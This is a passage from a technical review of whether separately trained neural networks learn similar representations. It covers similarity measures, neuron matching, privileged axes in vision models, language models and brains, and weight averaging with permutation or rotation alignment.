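If networks become similar because a task has few good solutions, similarity should increase as they approach a solution. Lu and colleagues found that the agreement between aligned networks increased through training. But Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the rotational alignment appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training images), long before accuracy peaked. Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement in the last layer was high after the first epoch and then fell. Over the rest of training, more accurate networks were less alike, with a correlation of −0.91 between accuracy and agreement.

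These results need not contradict each other, because the measures and architectures differ. Networks may quickly learn the same broad distinctions between images, then diverge in finer details that the task leaves open. Different measures would weight those details differently.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and the architecture drive alignment more than the final solution does. Most alignment again appeared in the first epoch when they trained a ResNet50 with MoCo, a method that learns from images without labels. This supports their conclusion and shows that early alignment does not require labels. However, learning the task may still contribute a lot when there are labels, because a network can learn a lot in one pass through a large dataset. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when in the first epoch the alignment appeared, and they acknowledge that their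 scores could miss later changes that matter for the task.

In the language models, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the outputs of larger models in a related set slowly became more alike late in training. Outputs and geometry may therefore converge at different stages of training.

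### The choice of inputs

Kapoor and colleagues also tested their ImageNet classifiers on 17 altered sets of images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers stayed about as well aligned as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers became less aligned, with the lowest alignment on the datasets where accuracy was lowest. Separately trained networks also disagree more in their outputs on unfamiliar images, and this result shows that at least part of the divergence is in the later layers.

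If two layers differed only by a rotation, the same rotation would align their activations on every input. A rotation that fits photographs but not silhouettes only approximates the relationship between the layers on photographs, and its score there doesn't measure how the networks process other images.

It also matters whether a study records activations before or after the ReLU. Suppose the values entering a ReLU layer are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, and a second network has the same values rotated. Before the ReLU, a linear map matches the two networks perfectly. After it, the best linear map from one to the other captures only about 70 percent of the variance for two neurons and a 45-degree rotation, and about 54 percent for a very wide layer and a random rotation. Two networks could therefore have identical geometry on one side of a ReLU and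 clearly different geometry on the other, so a linear match on both sides is evidence that they share axes. *Contravariance Theory* formalises this connection as a theorem.

### Different architectures and objectives

Networks with different architectures can still be somewhat similar. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that when they made a network deeper, the new layers appeared to fit between the old ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that early layers of one architecture best matched early layers of another, and late layers best matched late layers. This was true both when they allowed rotations and when they only matched individual neurons.

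The training data matters more for later layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and others on CIFAR-100, and found that the two groups had similar early layers but different later ones. An untrained network, used as a baseline, was much less similar to the trained ones. The similarity in early layers therefore came from training, even though the two groups had learned different classes.

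Models of molecules show how much representations can differ. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) examined ten models that predict properties of molecules from their atoms. He tested how easily the arrangement of the atoms, as opposed to which atoms are present, can be read from each model's last layer. He first used linear regression to remove from that layer everything that the proportions of the elements and the number of atoms could predict. He then trained a linear predictor on what was left to estimate the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between two electron levels. A predictor with no useful information would explain about 0 percent of the variance in the gap.

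The share explained ranged from 8 to 53 percent across models, and the training objective had the largest effect. The PaiNN architecture scored 53 percent when trained to predict the gap itself and 31 percent when trained to predict energy. The MACE architecture scored 44 percent when trained on the gap and 8 percent when trained on energy. Three architectures trained on the gap all scored between 44 and 53 percent.

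Steier uses "geometry" to mean the arrangement of atoms in a molecule, but his score is also relevant to the distances between representations. Rotating a representation does not change what a linear predictor can recover from it, so two layers with scores of 31 and 8 percent cannot be rotations of each other. PaiNN and MACE differed this much even when both had learned to predict energy from the same collection of small molecules, so a shared task does not guarantee a shared representational geometry across architectures.

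### Images and text

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In their experiments, the representations of vision and language models became more similar to each other as the models improved.

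*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of this trend came from model size. Larger models have wider layers, which inflates CKA even between unrelated networks. They also have more layers, and Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. The highest of many chance scores tends to rise with the number of comparisons.

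To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate each score against shuffled inputs:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same new order for all its layers, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Report (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t.

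A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example, while a perfect score of 1 remains 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. They conclude that the trend in global similarity largely disappears. The remaining correlations are much weaker evidence that better models share a geometry.

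Calibration hardly changed a different measure, mutual nearest neighbours, which finds each input's ten closest inputs in each of two models and counts how many appear on both lists. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours, whatever their width. After calibration, the score still had a correlation of about 0.85 with ability. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

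In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they connect all the inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree. One way to build it is to go through all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. The tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that both models have in common.

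With the same kind of calibration, each of the same 204 model pairs shared more links than chance would predict. Agreement generally rose with model size, and its rank correlation with agreement on nearest neighbours was 0.968. So the convergence is not limited to local neighbourhoods.

They then required the distances to agree as well. They weighted each shared neighbour or link by exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after scaling. The weight is 1 when the lengths are equal and falls as they diverge, more steeply for smaller τ.

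| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule must lower the score, so the decline alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the advantage of larger models also faded as the rule became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge much more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them. They found the same pattern with videos and text.

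The neighbour scores in the table are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. Whether that is close depends on how much the lengths vary within each model. Distances in high-dimensional spaces are often all similar, so even in unrelated models the lengths might differ by less than 20 percent. Shuffling the inputs cannot test for this, because it removes most of the shared links along with any agreement between their lengths. A better baseline would keep the shared links and shuffle only their lengths.

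These vision and language models differ in data, objective and architecture, so the weak match between their distances does not limit how similar two seeds of one network can be. But it is evidence against the idea that these models share a common geometry in different coordinates. A rotation preserves every distance, so two representations that match only in which inputs are neighbours are not the same representation in different bases.

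## Do individual neurons match across networks?

Rotation-invariant scores can't show whether two networks share their axes, so researchers pair the neurons of one network with those of another and measure how similar the paired neurons are. They would be no more similar than after a random rotation of one layer if the bases were unrelated, while every neuron would have a nearly perfect match if the networks had the same neurons in a different order.

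### Pairing neurons by correlation

Li and colleagues ran this test on their four image classifiers, which are variants of AlexNet with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, so the researchers treated each filter as one neuron and collected its activations at every position in every image of the ImageNet validation set. They then computed the correlation between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a neuron's activations, which makes it suitable for ReLU layers.

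Li and colleagues paired the neurons in two ways: greedily, which let several neurons share a partner, and one-to-one. In the first layer, the greedy correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pair to about 0.3 for the worst. Both methods chose the same partner for most neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same job. For example, if one network has six filters for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one pairing has to match one of the six with an almost unrelated filter.

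Deeper layers matched much less well:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

Every later layer offers more possible partners than the first, so a shortage of candidates can't explain the decline. The decline doesn't seem to come from using correlation either. Li and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated the matching with mutual information, which can detect nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

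A neuron with no single partner might still match a combination of a few neurons in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted linear maps that predict each neuron in one network from all the neurons in the same layer of the other, with a penalty on weight size that drives most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons out of 96 predicted each neuron fairly well, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons out of 256 gave an error of 0.392 compared with 0.372 without the penalty.

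Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of neurons span subspaces that are common to several networks, but "the specific basis vectors learned are not". The sparse maps are nevertheless evidence against the strongest form of the arbitrary basis hypothesis, because a random rotation would mix every neuron with all the others. In a layer of 96 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, the five largest contributions to a rotated neuron would account for about a quarter of its variance. In the real first layer, about five neurons explained roughly half of the variance, and all 96 explained about two thirds. These last two estimates assume that a map that predicts nothing has an error of 0.5, which is about the error under the heaviest penalty. So the first layers of these networks seem to differ mostly by mixing within small groups of neurons, and some neurons hardly mix at all.

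The maps provide little evidence about layers three to five. Without a penalty, the maps' errors in these layers were between 0.43 and 0.48, so they predicted very little. The fitting may have failed, since a light penalty lowered the error in every layer. Adding a penalty can't lower the error on the same data if the original fit was complete. Li and colleagues did not fully understand the poor results and drew no strong conclusions from them.

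### Matching groups of neurons

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter test for matching groups of neurons. A group X in one network matches a group Y in the other if each neuron in X is approximately a weighted sum of neurons in Y, and vice versa. The error can be at most a fraction ε of the size of the neuron's activations, so at ε = 0.5 the sum must capture at least 75 percent of the squared activations.

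Suppose one layer holds three uncorrelated values a, b and c, and another holds a, b + c and b − c. All three neurons in the first layer match all three in the second, but this match splits into two smaller ones. One matches a with a, and the other matches b and c with b + c and b − c, which can't be split further without a large error. Wang and colleagues call matches that can't be split simple, and they proved that every match is a union of simple matches. If two layers had the same neurons in a different order, every simple match would be between one neuron in each layer. If the bases were unrelated, a match would have to involve a large part of the layer.

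To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all neurons in both layers, removes any that the other side can't reproduce, and repeats this until no more need removing. The similarity score is the share of neurons that remain:

s = (|X\*| + |Y\*|) / (|X| + |Y|)

Here X\* and Y\* are the groups in the largest match, and the vertical bars count neurons.

Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, five copies for each experiment, and compared their layers after the ReLU. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the scores were close to zero. Layers near the input and some near the output scored higher, but even those contained very few small simple matches. Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement near the output to the labels, which both networks have to predict.

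These near-zero scores can coexist with the high CKA scores for similar classifiers because the two measures treat partial agreement differently. CKA gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whereas Wang and colleagues' score counts every neuron equally and requires each one to pass a threshold. When one neuron fails, it can also make others fail. For example, suppose one layer holds a and b and another holds a + b and c, where a, b and c are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With ε = 0.5, the algorithm removes a and b because the second layer captures only half the variance of each. It then has to remove a + b, although the first layer originally reproduced it exactly. The score is 0, while CKA is 0.5 if a + b is scaled to the same variance as the others.

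Wang and colleagues were unsure whether their result meant that the networks had learned completely different representations or that their measure was a bad one. The toy example suggests that the measure is at least partly responsible. Their results show that small groups of neurons rarely correspond exactly, but they can't show whether the neurons match better than they would in an arbitrary basis.

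### Rotating away from the neuron basis

To test whether two networks' axes match better than chance, Khosla and Williams rotated the axes of one network's layer while keeping its geometry fixed. They drew a random rotation Q and applied it gradually, as the fractional power Q^α. At α = 0 the layer is in its neuron basis, and at α = 1 it is fully rotated. If Q were a quarter turn in a two-neuron layer, α = 0.5 would be a turn of 45 degrees. At each step they computed the soft matching score between the rotated layer and the same layer of a second network. If the bases were unrelated, the score should stay about the same, because no basis of the first network would be closer to the second network's neurons than any other.

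Instead, it fell gradually as α increased. This happened in both early and late layers of two ResNet20 image classifiers trained from different seeds. It also happened when Khosla and Williams compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, or a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. The axes of these networks are therefore related, even when the architecture or the classes differ. Kapoor and colleagues later quantified the same effect using random rotations.

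The sweep doesn't show that most neurons have a close partner. A drop in the score from 0.4 to 0.3 would be evidence against unrelated bases, as would a drop from 0.95 to 0.3, but only the second would mean that the networks had nearly the same neurons.

### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using a similar measure, the correlation between neurons after the best one-to-one pairing, averaged over all layers. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different starting weights, at widths up to 32 times the normal one. In theory, two infinitely wide networks would have the same neurons, because each layer would contain every kind of neuron in the same proportions. If ordinary wide networks were approaching this limit, the matched correlation should rise toward 1 with width. It stayed almost constant. (Averaging the weights of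 two networks after matching their neurons does work better at greater widths, but this seems to be mostly because wide networks tolerate noise better.)

Brown and colleagues also compared trained pairs with pairs of untrained networks. At all but the narrowest width, the untrained pairs had the higher matched correlation, so training made the neurons harder to match. They took this as evidence against convergent learning of the neuron basis.

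Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose two trained layers have a matched correlation of 0.4, which drops to 0.3 when we rotate one of them, and two untrained layers have a matched correlation of 0.5. The trained layers' axes would then match better than arbitrary axes with the same geometry, even though training lowered the matched correlation.

An untrained pair can score highly without any special axes, because the score also depends on how many directions the activations vary along. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally along two directions, and each of its 64 neurons is a random mixture of the two. The neurons then point in random directions around a circle, about 6 degrees apart on average. A neuron in a second such layer will usually have a match within a few degrees, with a correlation above 0.99. If the activations varied along 50 directions,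 the best match among 64 random neurons would typically have a correlation of only about a third.

In untrained image networks, the activations probably vary mostly along a few directions, since many random filters respond mainly to broad properties such as brightness. Training would then spread the activations over more directions and make chance matches rarer. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows why a lower raw score after training need not mean that the axes became less related. The rotated copy is the better baseline for testing whether the bases are unrelated, because it has the same geometry as the original. Comparison with the untrained pair instead shows whether training makes the neurons more alike overall.

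Brown and colleagues also found that neurons match better when two networks share their early blocks. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze those blocks, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the matched correlation significantly, both in ConvNeXt networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. So some of the mismatch between later layers comes from differences in the early ones.

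These architectures pass a running total from block to block, which may explain why later blocks keep the same axes. Two networks that inherit the same early blocks start with the same axes.

### Could ReLU outputs exaggerate the effect?

A ReLU neuron's output is never negative and is often zero for most inputs. Rotating the layer destroys this pattern because each new axis mixes many neurons and takes both positive and negative values. The matching score could therefore drop partly because the rotated activations no longer look like ReLU outputs, even if the original neurons had nothing special in common across networks.

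A simple model shows that this can happen. Two layers of 64 neurons receive the same independent, normally distributed values in two randomly related bases, and each layer then applies a ReLU. The axes are unrelated by construction, so the best pairing before the ReLU has an average correlation of about 0.26 by chance. After the ReLU, the matching score is about 8 percent higher in the original basis than after a random rotation of one layer's outputs. The difference grows to about 40 percent if each neuron has a negative bias that leaves it active for only a tenth of the inputs. Two slightly correlated sparse neurons tend to peak on some of the same inputs, whereas a rotated neuron blends the peaks of all 64.

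Sparsity could therefore explain some of the effect in studies that rotate activations after the ReLU. It could explain differences of 10 or 20 percent, but it would have to be extreme to explain the largest differences Kapoor and colleagues found, where the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones.

Researchers could avoid the problem by matching neurons before the ReLU, or by applying the rotation there and then applying the ReLU to the rotated values, which keeps them non-negative. They could also repeat the sweep on untrained networks. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, rotating an untrained layer before its ReLU gives another equally likely untrained layer, so any drop in the score after the ReLU must come from the nonlinearity and not from learned axes. Khosla and Williams' main sweeps include none of these controls.

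Some of the evidence for shared axes comes from weights rather than activations. Khosla and Williams point to earlier findings that the first layers of deep convolutional networks trained on natural images consistently learn edge detectors. When they randomly rotated the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet, the edge detectors almost disappeared. If every training run chose its own random rotation, most runs would also have almost no edge detectors, but they do have them. This argument covers only the first layer, since the weights of deeper layers are much harder to interpret.

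### Brains

Brains have no literal ReLU layers, so comparing them with networks can show whether shared axes require a common architecture. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. The scans measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, so an "axis" here is the response of one voxel.

When networks were compared with the brain, linear regression, which allows the network's neurons to mix freely, gave similar rankings for every model and brain region. Soft matching, which doesn't allow this mixing, gave higher scores for the ventral stream, the visual pathway associated with recognizing objects, than for two other pathways. By this measure, the convolutional networks were also closer to the ventral stream than the transformers were. Regression would not detect this difference if both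 kinds of network contained the same information but only the convolutional networks represented it along axes like the brain's. That would make sense if the transformer activations came from the residual stream, whose architecture allows any rotation.

Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher extended the rotation test in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024). They found that vision networks, hearing networks and the sensory areas of the brain all have axes that match across systems better than randomly rotated ones, according to *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026). Many neurons or voxels in higher-level brain regions also respond to the same feature in different people.

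Brains and networks could share axes because of the statistics of natural images and sounds, the demands of similar tasks, or a general advantage of sparse responses. The rotation test alone can't distinguish these causes. Brains and networks don't share a seed, optimizer or set of starting weights, so those can't explain the shared axes.

### The residual stream of language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to 12 language models from six families. Most were transformers, but three were Mamba models, which use a different architecture. They fed each model 627 sentences and averaged the residual stream activations over each sentence's tokens. They left out the first token and some final tokens, whose enormous activations inflated the scores.

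They match coordinates greedily, pairing each coordinate in one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other. They choose the pairs using one part of the sentences and measure the correlations on the rest, so a pair can't score well just because it fits the sentences used to choose it. They also search for the rotation that gives the highest score and test it on new sentences. If two models had the same axes in a different order, no rotation could beat the original basis.

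The table compares the original axes with random rotations. In the first row, the reference model is Pythia-160M. The other two rows show how well the coordinates of all 12 models predict the responses of individual voxels in the language areas of people reading the same sentences.

| Comparison | Original axes | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M and other models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
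| Models and brain scans, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Models and brain scans, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes scored higher than rotated ones for all 12 pairs of language models, and for all 12 models in both brain experiments. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds had the highest score of any pair in the original basis, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for models from different families. So a shared architecture makes two models more alike overall, but doesn't make their axes noticeably more related.

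In comparisons between language models, the best rotation scored much higher than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". Random rotation lowered the average match between models by only about 8 percent, so nearly all of the match comes from shared geometry rather than shared axes. They say the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory brain areas. They suggest that language may require the same activations to carry many kinds of information at once, which would leave less room for each kind to have its own axis.

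A basis can also be special because its axes correspond to properties people can name, whether or not those axes recur across models. De Varda and colleagues tested this by matching single coordinates to properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. Random rotation lowered the average score for every type of property, by 0.018 to 0.054. They also trained a linear predictor to read these properties from all the coordinates, and its weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original basis than after random rotation. Single coordinates of the stream therefore correspond to nameable properties somewhat better than random directions do, but much less well than well-chosen directions do.

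De Varda and colleagues also followed pairs of Pythia models with different seeds through training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original axes scored 0.003 higher than rotated ones, which is not clearly different from zero. By the end of training, this advantage had grown at every size, to an average of 0.014, so the shared axes in these models are mostly learned. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens. Unlike Brown and colleagues' comparison, this one measures the advantage over a rotated copy at each stage, so a change in the overall geometry is less likely to hide a change in how well the axes match.

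Adam can single out some coordinates of the stream, but that doesn't explain why the same response patterns recur across runs. De Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the coordinates may get their responses from neurons in the MLPs, the parts of the transformer blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron. If a few MLP neurons supply most of the input to one coordinate, and those neurons recur across runs, the coordinate's responses would recur too.

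### Neurons inside transformer blocks

Kapoor and colleagues found no clear advantage for the original axes in vision transformers, but *Contravariance Theory* argues that this doesn't rule out shared axes, because tests on the residual stream would miss them. Its theorems predict that, under certain conditions, two transformers will share axes in their MLPs and have corresponding components in their attention layers (which combine information from different tokens), but won't share axes in the stream. The small effect in language models goes slightly beyond this prediction. It is also small enough that a similar effect in vision transformers could be hard to detect with only two copies.

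Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared MLP neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They found that only a small minority of neurons in one model have a close counterpart in the others, even though the MLP's nonlinearity rules out arbitrary rotations.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) points out that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. If each feature is spread over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several features, two runs could learn the same features but divide them among their neurons differently. Matching neurons one to one would then miss much of what the networks share, even though their hidden layers don't differ by an arbitrary rotation.

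## Can parts of one network be used in another?

Similarity and matching scores compare two networks without changing either. A more direct test is to combine the networks and check whether the result still works. Researchers either average the networks' weights or feed the output of one network's early layers into the other's late layers.

### Averaging the weights

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks with the same layout, each written as one long vector. The straight line between them contains the networks (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.5 is the plain average. The loss barrier measures how much worse the networks on the line are than the two at its ends:

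B = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }

Here L is the loss. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers say that the networks have linear mode connectivity.

Separately trained networks usually have a high barrier between them, and a different ordering of the neurons is enough to cause one. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) with two hidden neurons. The first receives x and has an outgoing weight of 1, and the second receives y and has an outgoing weight of −1. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the function. But if we average the weights of the original and swapped networks, both neurons receive (x + y)/2 and both outgoing weights are 0, so the output is always 0.

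Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that if two wide enough networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent, some reordering of one network's neurons will probably remove the barrier between them. The conjecture is very hard to refute, because a failed search doesn't show that no good ordering exists, and there are too many orderings to check them all. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated in *Git Re-Basin* that a ResNet-50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹.

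*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates a weak form of the claim that networks can be connected by reordering their neurons from a strong one. In the weak form, the right ordering may depend on which two networks are being connected. The strong form requires one ordering per network that works for all the others at once, and only this form would give every training run a common list of neurons.

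### How Git Re-Basin finds an ordering

Ainsworth and colleagues looked for the ordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Their weight-matching algorithm works through the hidden layers one at a time:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For neuron i of A and neuron j of B, multiply the corresponding incoming weights and add up the products, then do the same for the outgoing weights. The sum of the two totals is the pair's score.
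3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's neurons to match. Each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so B's function stays the same.
4. Move on to another hidden layer, and keep going through all of them in random order until nothing changes.

The algorithm has to revisit layers because the scores in one layer depend on the order of the neurons in the layers next to it. It always stops, but it may not find the best ordering, because doing so is computationally intractable in general. It needs no data and usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

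Ainsworth and colleagues also tried two other methods. One pairs neurons by their activations, and the other learns an ordering by training on the loss of the averaged network. The learned ordering gave the lowest barriers by a fairly small margin, but took far more computation.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between two small networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 networks of normal width still had a barrier after weight matching, but much wider ones had none. On ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67 percent. Reordering didn't remove the barrier early in training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why it disappears later.

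Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a network for which no reordering of neurons removes the loss barrier. Ordinary training didn't produce this network, so it doesn't contradict the conjecture, but it shows that the conjecture depends on which solutions training finds. They suspected that in narrow networks, the layers from two training runs are related by linear maps other than permutations. That would be closer to one representation in different bases, although such maps aren't exact symmetries of a ReLU layer.

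### Repairing the averaged network

Part of the barrier arises because averaging neurons that aren't perfectly correlated reduces their variance. If two matched neurons have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance, or 70 percent of it when ρ is 0.4. Each layer of the averaged network passes weakened signals to the next, so the reduction builds up with depth.

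Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, corrected this by rescaling the values that enter each nonlinearity. The correction uses a few passes over training data to measure each neuron's mean and standard deviation in the two original networks, then sets the merged neuron's mean and standard deviation to the averages of those values (*PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, 2023).

The correction reduced the barrier by 74 percent for ResNet50 on ImageNet and by 90 percent for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. According to the code page for *REPAIR*, merging VGG11 networks lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points without the correction and about 5 with it, and a wider version lost no accuracy with the correction. But the corrected network no longer lies exactly on the straight line between the originals. The correction's success shows that the merged neurons carry useful signals at the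 wrong scale, which is a weaker claim than the original conjecture.

### Low barriers without matching neurons

A low barrier doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have the same neurons in a different order. In the widened ResNet20 networks that Brown and colleagues trained, the barrier after matching fell as width increased, but the correlation between matched neurons stayed almost constant, so better matches can't explain the lower barrier.

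They then averaged the networks without reordering any neurons, and found that this barrier also fell with width. Finally, they averaged a trained network with an untrained, random one whose weights had the same size. This reduced the trained network's accuracy, but the reduction also shrank with width. When two wide networks are averaged, the weights of each seem to act partly as noise that does little harm to the other.

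Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged successfully without reordering. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the plain average lost, with and without weight matching.

| Network and dataset | Width | Loss without reordering | Loss with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
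| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The averaged network did worse after weight matching in three of the four rows, but some of these differences may be due to chance, since each row covers only three merges. Randomly shuffling one network's neurons before averaging did little harm.

The explanation that Ito and colleagues offer is almost the opposite of matching neurons. Their networks used only a small part of each wide layer. If two networks each use 5 percent of a layer's neurons, chosen at random, then about 95 percent of the neurons one network uses are idle in the other. The average then contains both networks side by side, with every weight halved. In a network of L layers without biases, the signal halves at each layer, so the output is approximately

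(1/2)ᴸ × (output of A + output of B)

The factor in front doesn't change which class scores highest, so the merged network makes the same predictions as an ensemble that adds the two networks' outputs. The merged network's confidence is too low, so Ito and colleagues had to rescale its outputs before the loss barrier also came close to zero.

This happened only with strong weight decay, which leaves many neurons nearly unused. With 30 times less weight decay, the averaged VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers again. In a theoretical study of two-layer ReLU networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu found that as width grows, the barrier after reordering falls, rises and then falls again (a "double descent") rather than shrinking steadily.

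Two networks can therefore have a low barrier because their neurons match or because they barely overlap. It is more informative to compare the barriers with and without reordering the neurons for the same pair of networks. On ImageNet, reordering removed two thirds of the barrier at normal width. Tolerance to noise can't explain this drop, since both averages mix the same two sets of weights. So the neurons of those networks are related, but because some of the barrier remains, it is unclear how closely.

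### Adding rotations for transformers

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes in its summary of the field that interpolating in a straight line between two networks' raw weights usually fails, but often works once researchers account for symmetries. In transformers, those symmetries include rotations of the residual stream and permutations of the neurons inside the blocks. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the approach to models that send each token through only some of their parts.

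Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used both kinds of symmetry to align small transformers trained from different seeds. They needed three things for each pair:

- one rotation for the whole residual stream;
- a permutation of the hidden neurons in each block;
- a permutation of the attention heads in each block. (A head is one of several parallel units that move information between tokens.)

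The query and key matrices in an attention head can also be written in different bases, since an invertible change to one can be cancelled by a matching change to the other. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Theus and colleagues avoided choosing a basis by comparing the product of each pair, which doesn't depend on that choice.

The weight-matching method finds the rotation by solving the Procrustes problem on the weights that read from or write to the stream. A second method improves that solution by training. At each step it aligns network B, mixes B's weights with A's, measures the mixed network's loss on real data, and adjusts the alignment to reduce that loss. Training changes only the alignment, not the original weights of A or B. The table gives the loss barriers, including those for a version of the trained alignment that allows only permutations of the stream.

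| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the language model, a barrier of 4.35 means that the merged network typically gives the correct next token about 1/77 of the probability the original networks give it. With a barrier of 0.41, it gives the token about two thirds of that probability.

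This is some of the most direct evidence that trained networks can perform the same computation in different bases. Rotating the stream removed a barrier that permuting its coordinates could not, while permutations were enough for the neurons inside the blocks. We would expect this from the architecture, and it fits de Varda and colleagues' finding that language models' stream axes are only weakly related.

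Theus and colleagues also found that the rotation from weight matching turned different planes of the stream by angles spread almost evenly around the circle, and they took this as a sign that the rotation was largely arbitrary. But a large random permutation has nearly the same spread of angles, so this result doesn't distinguish unrelated axes from reordered ones. The comparison with the permutation-only version is better evidence.

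The trained alignment tunes the 32,640 adjustable numbers in a 256-dimensional rotation to lower the merged network's loss. It might therefore succeed partly by turning B so that its weights interfere less with A's. Repeating the procedure with an untrained network as B, similar to Brown and colleagues' control, would show how much this matters. The models were also small, with six layers each, and the language model still had a clear loss barrier.

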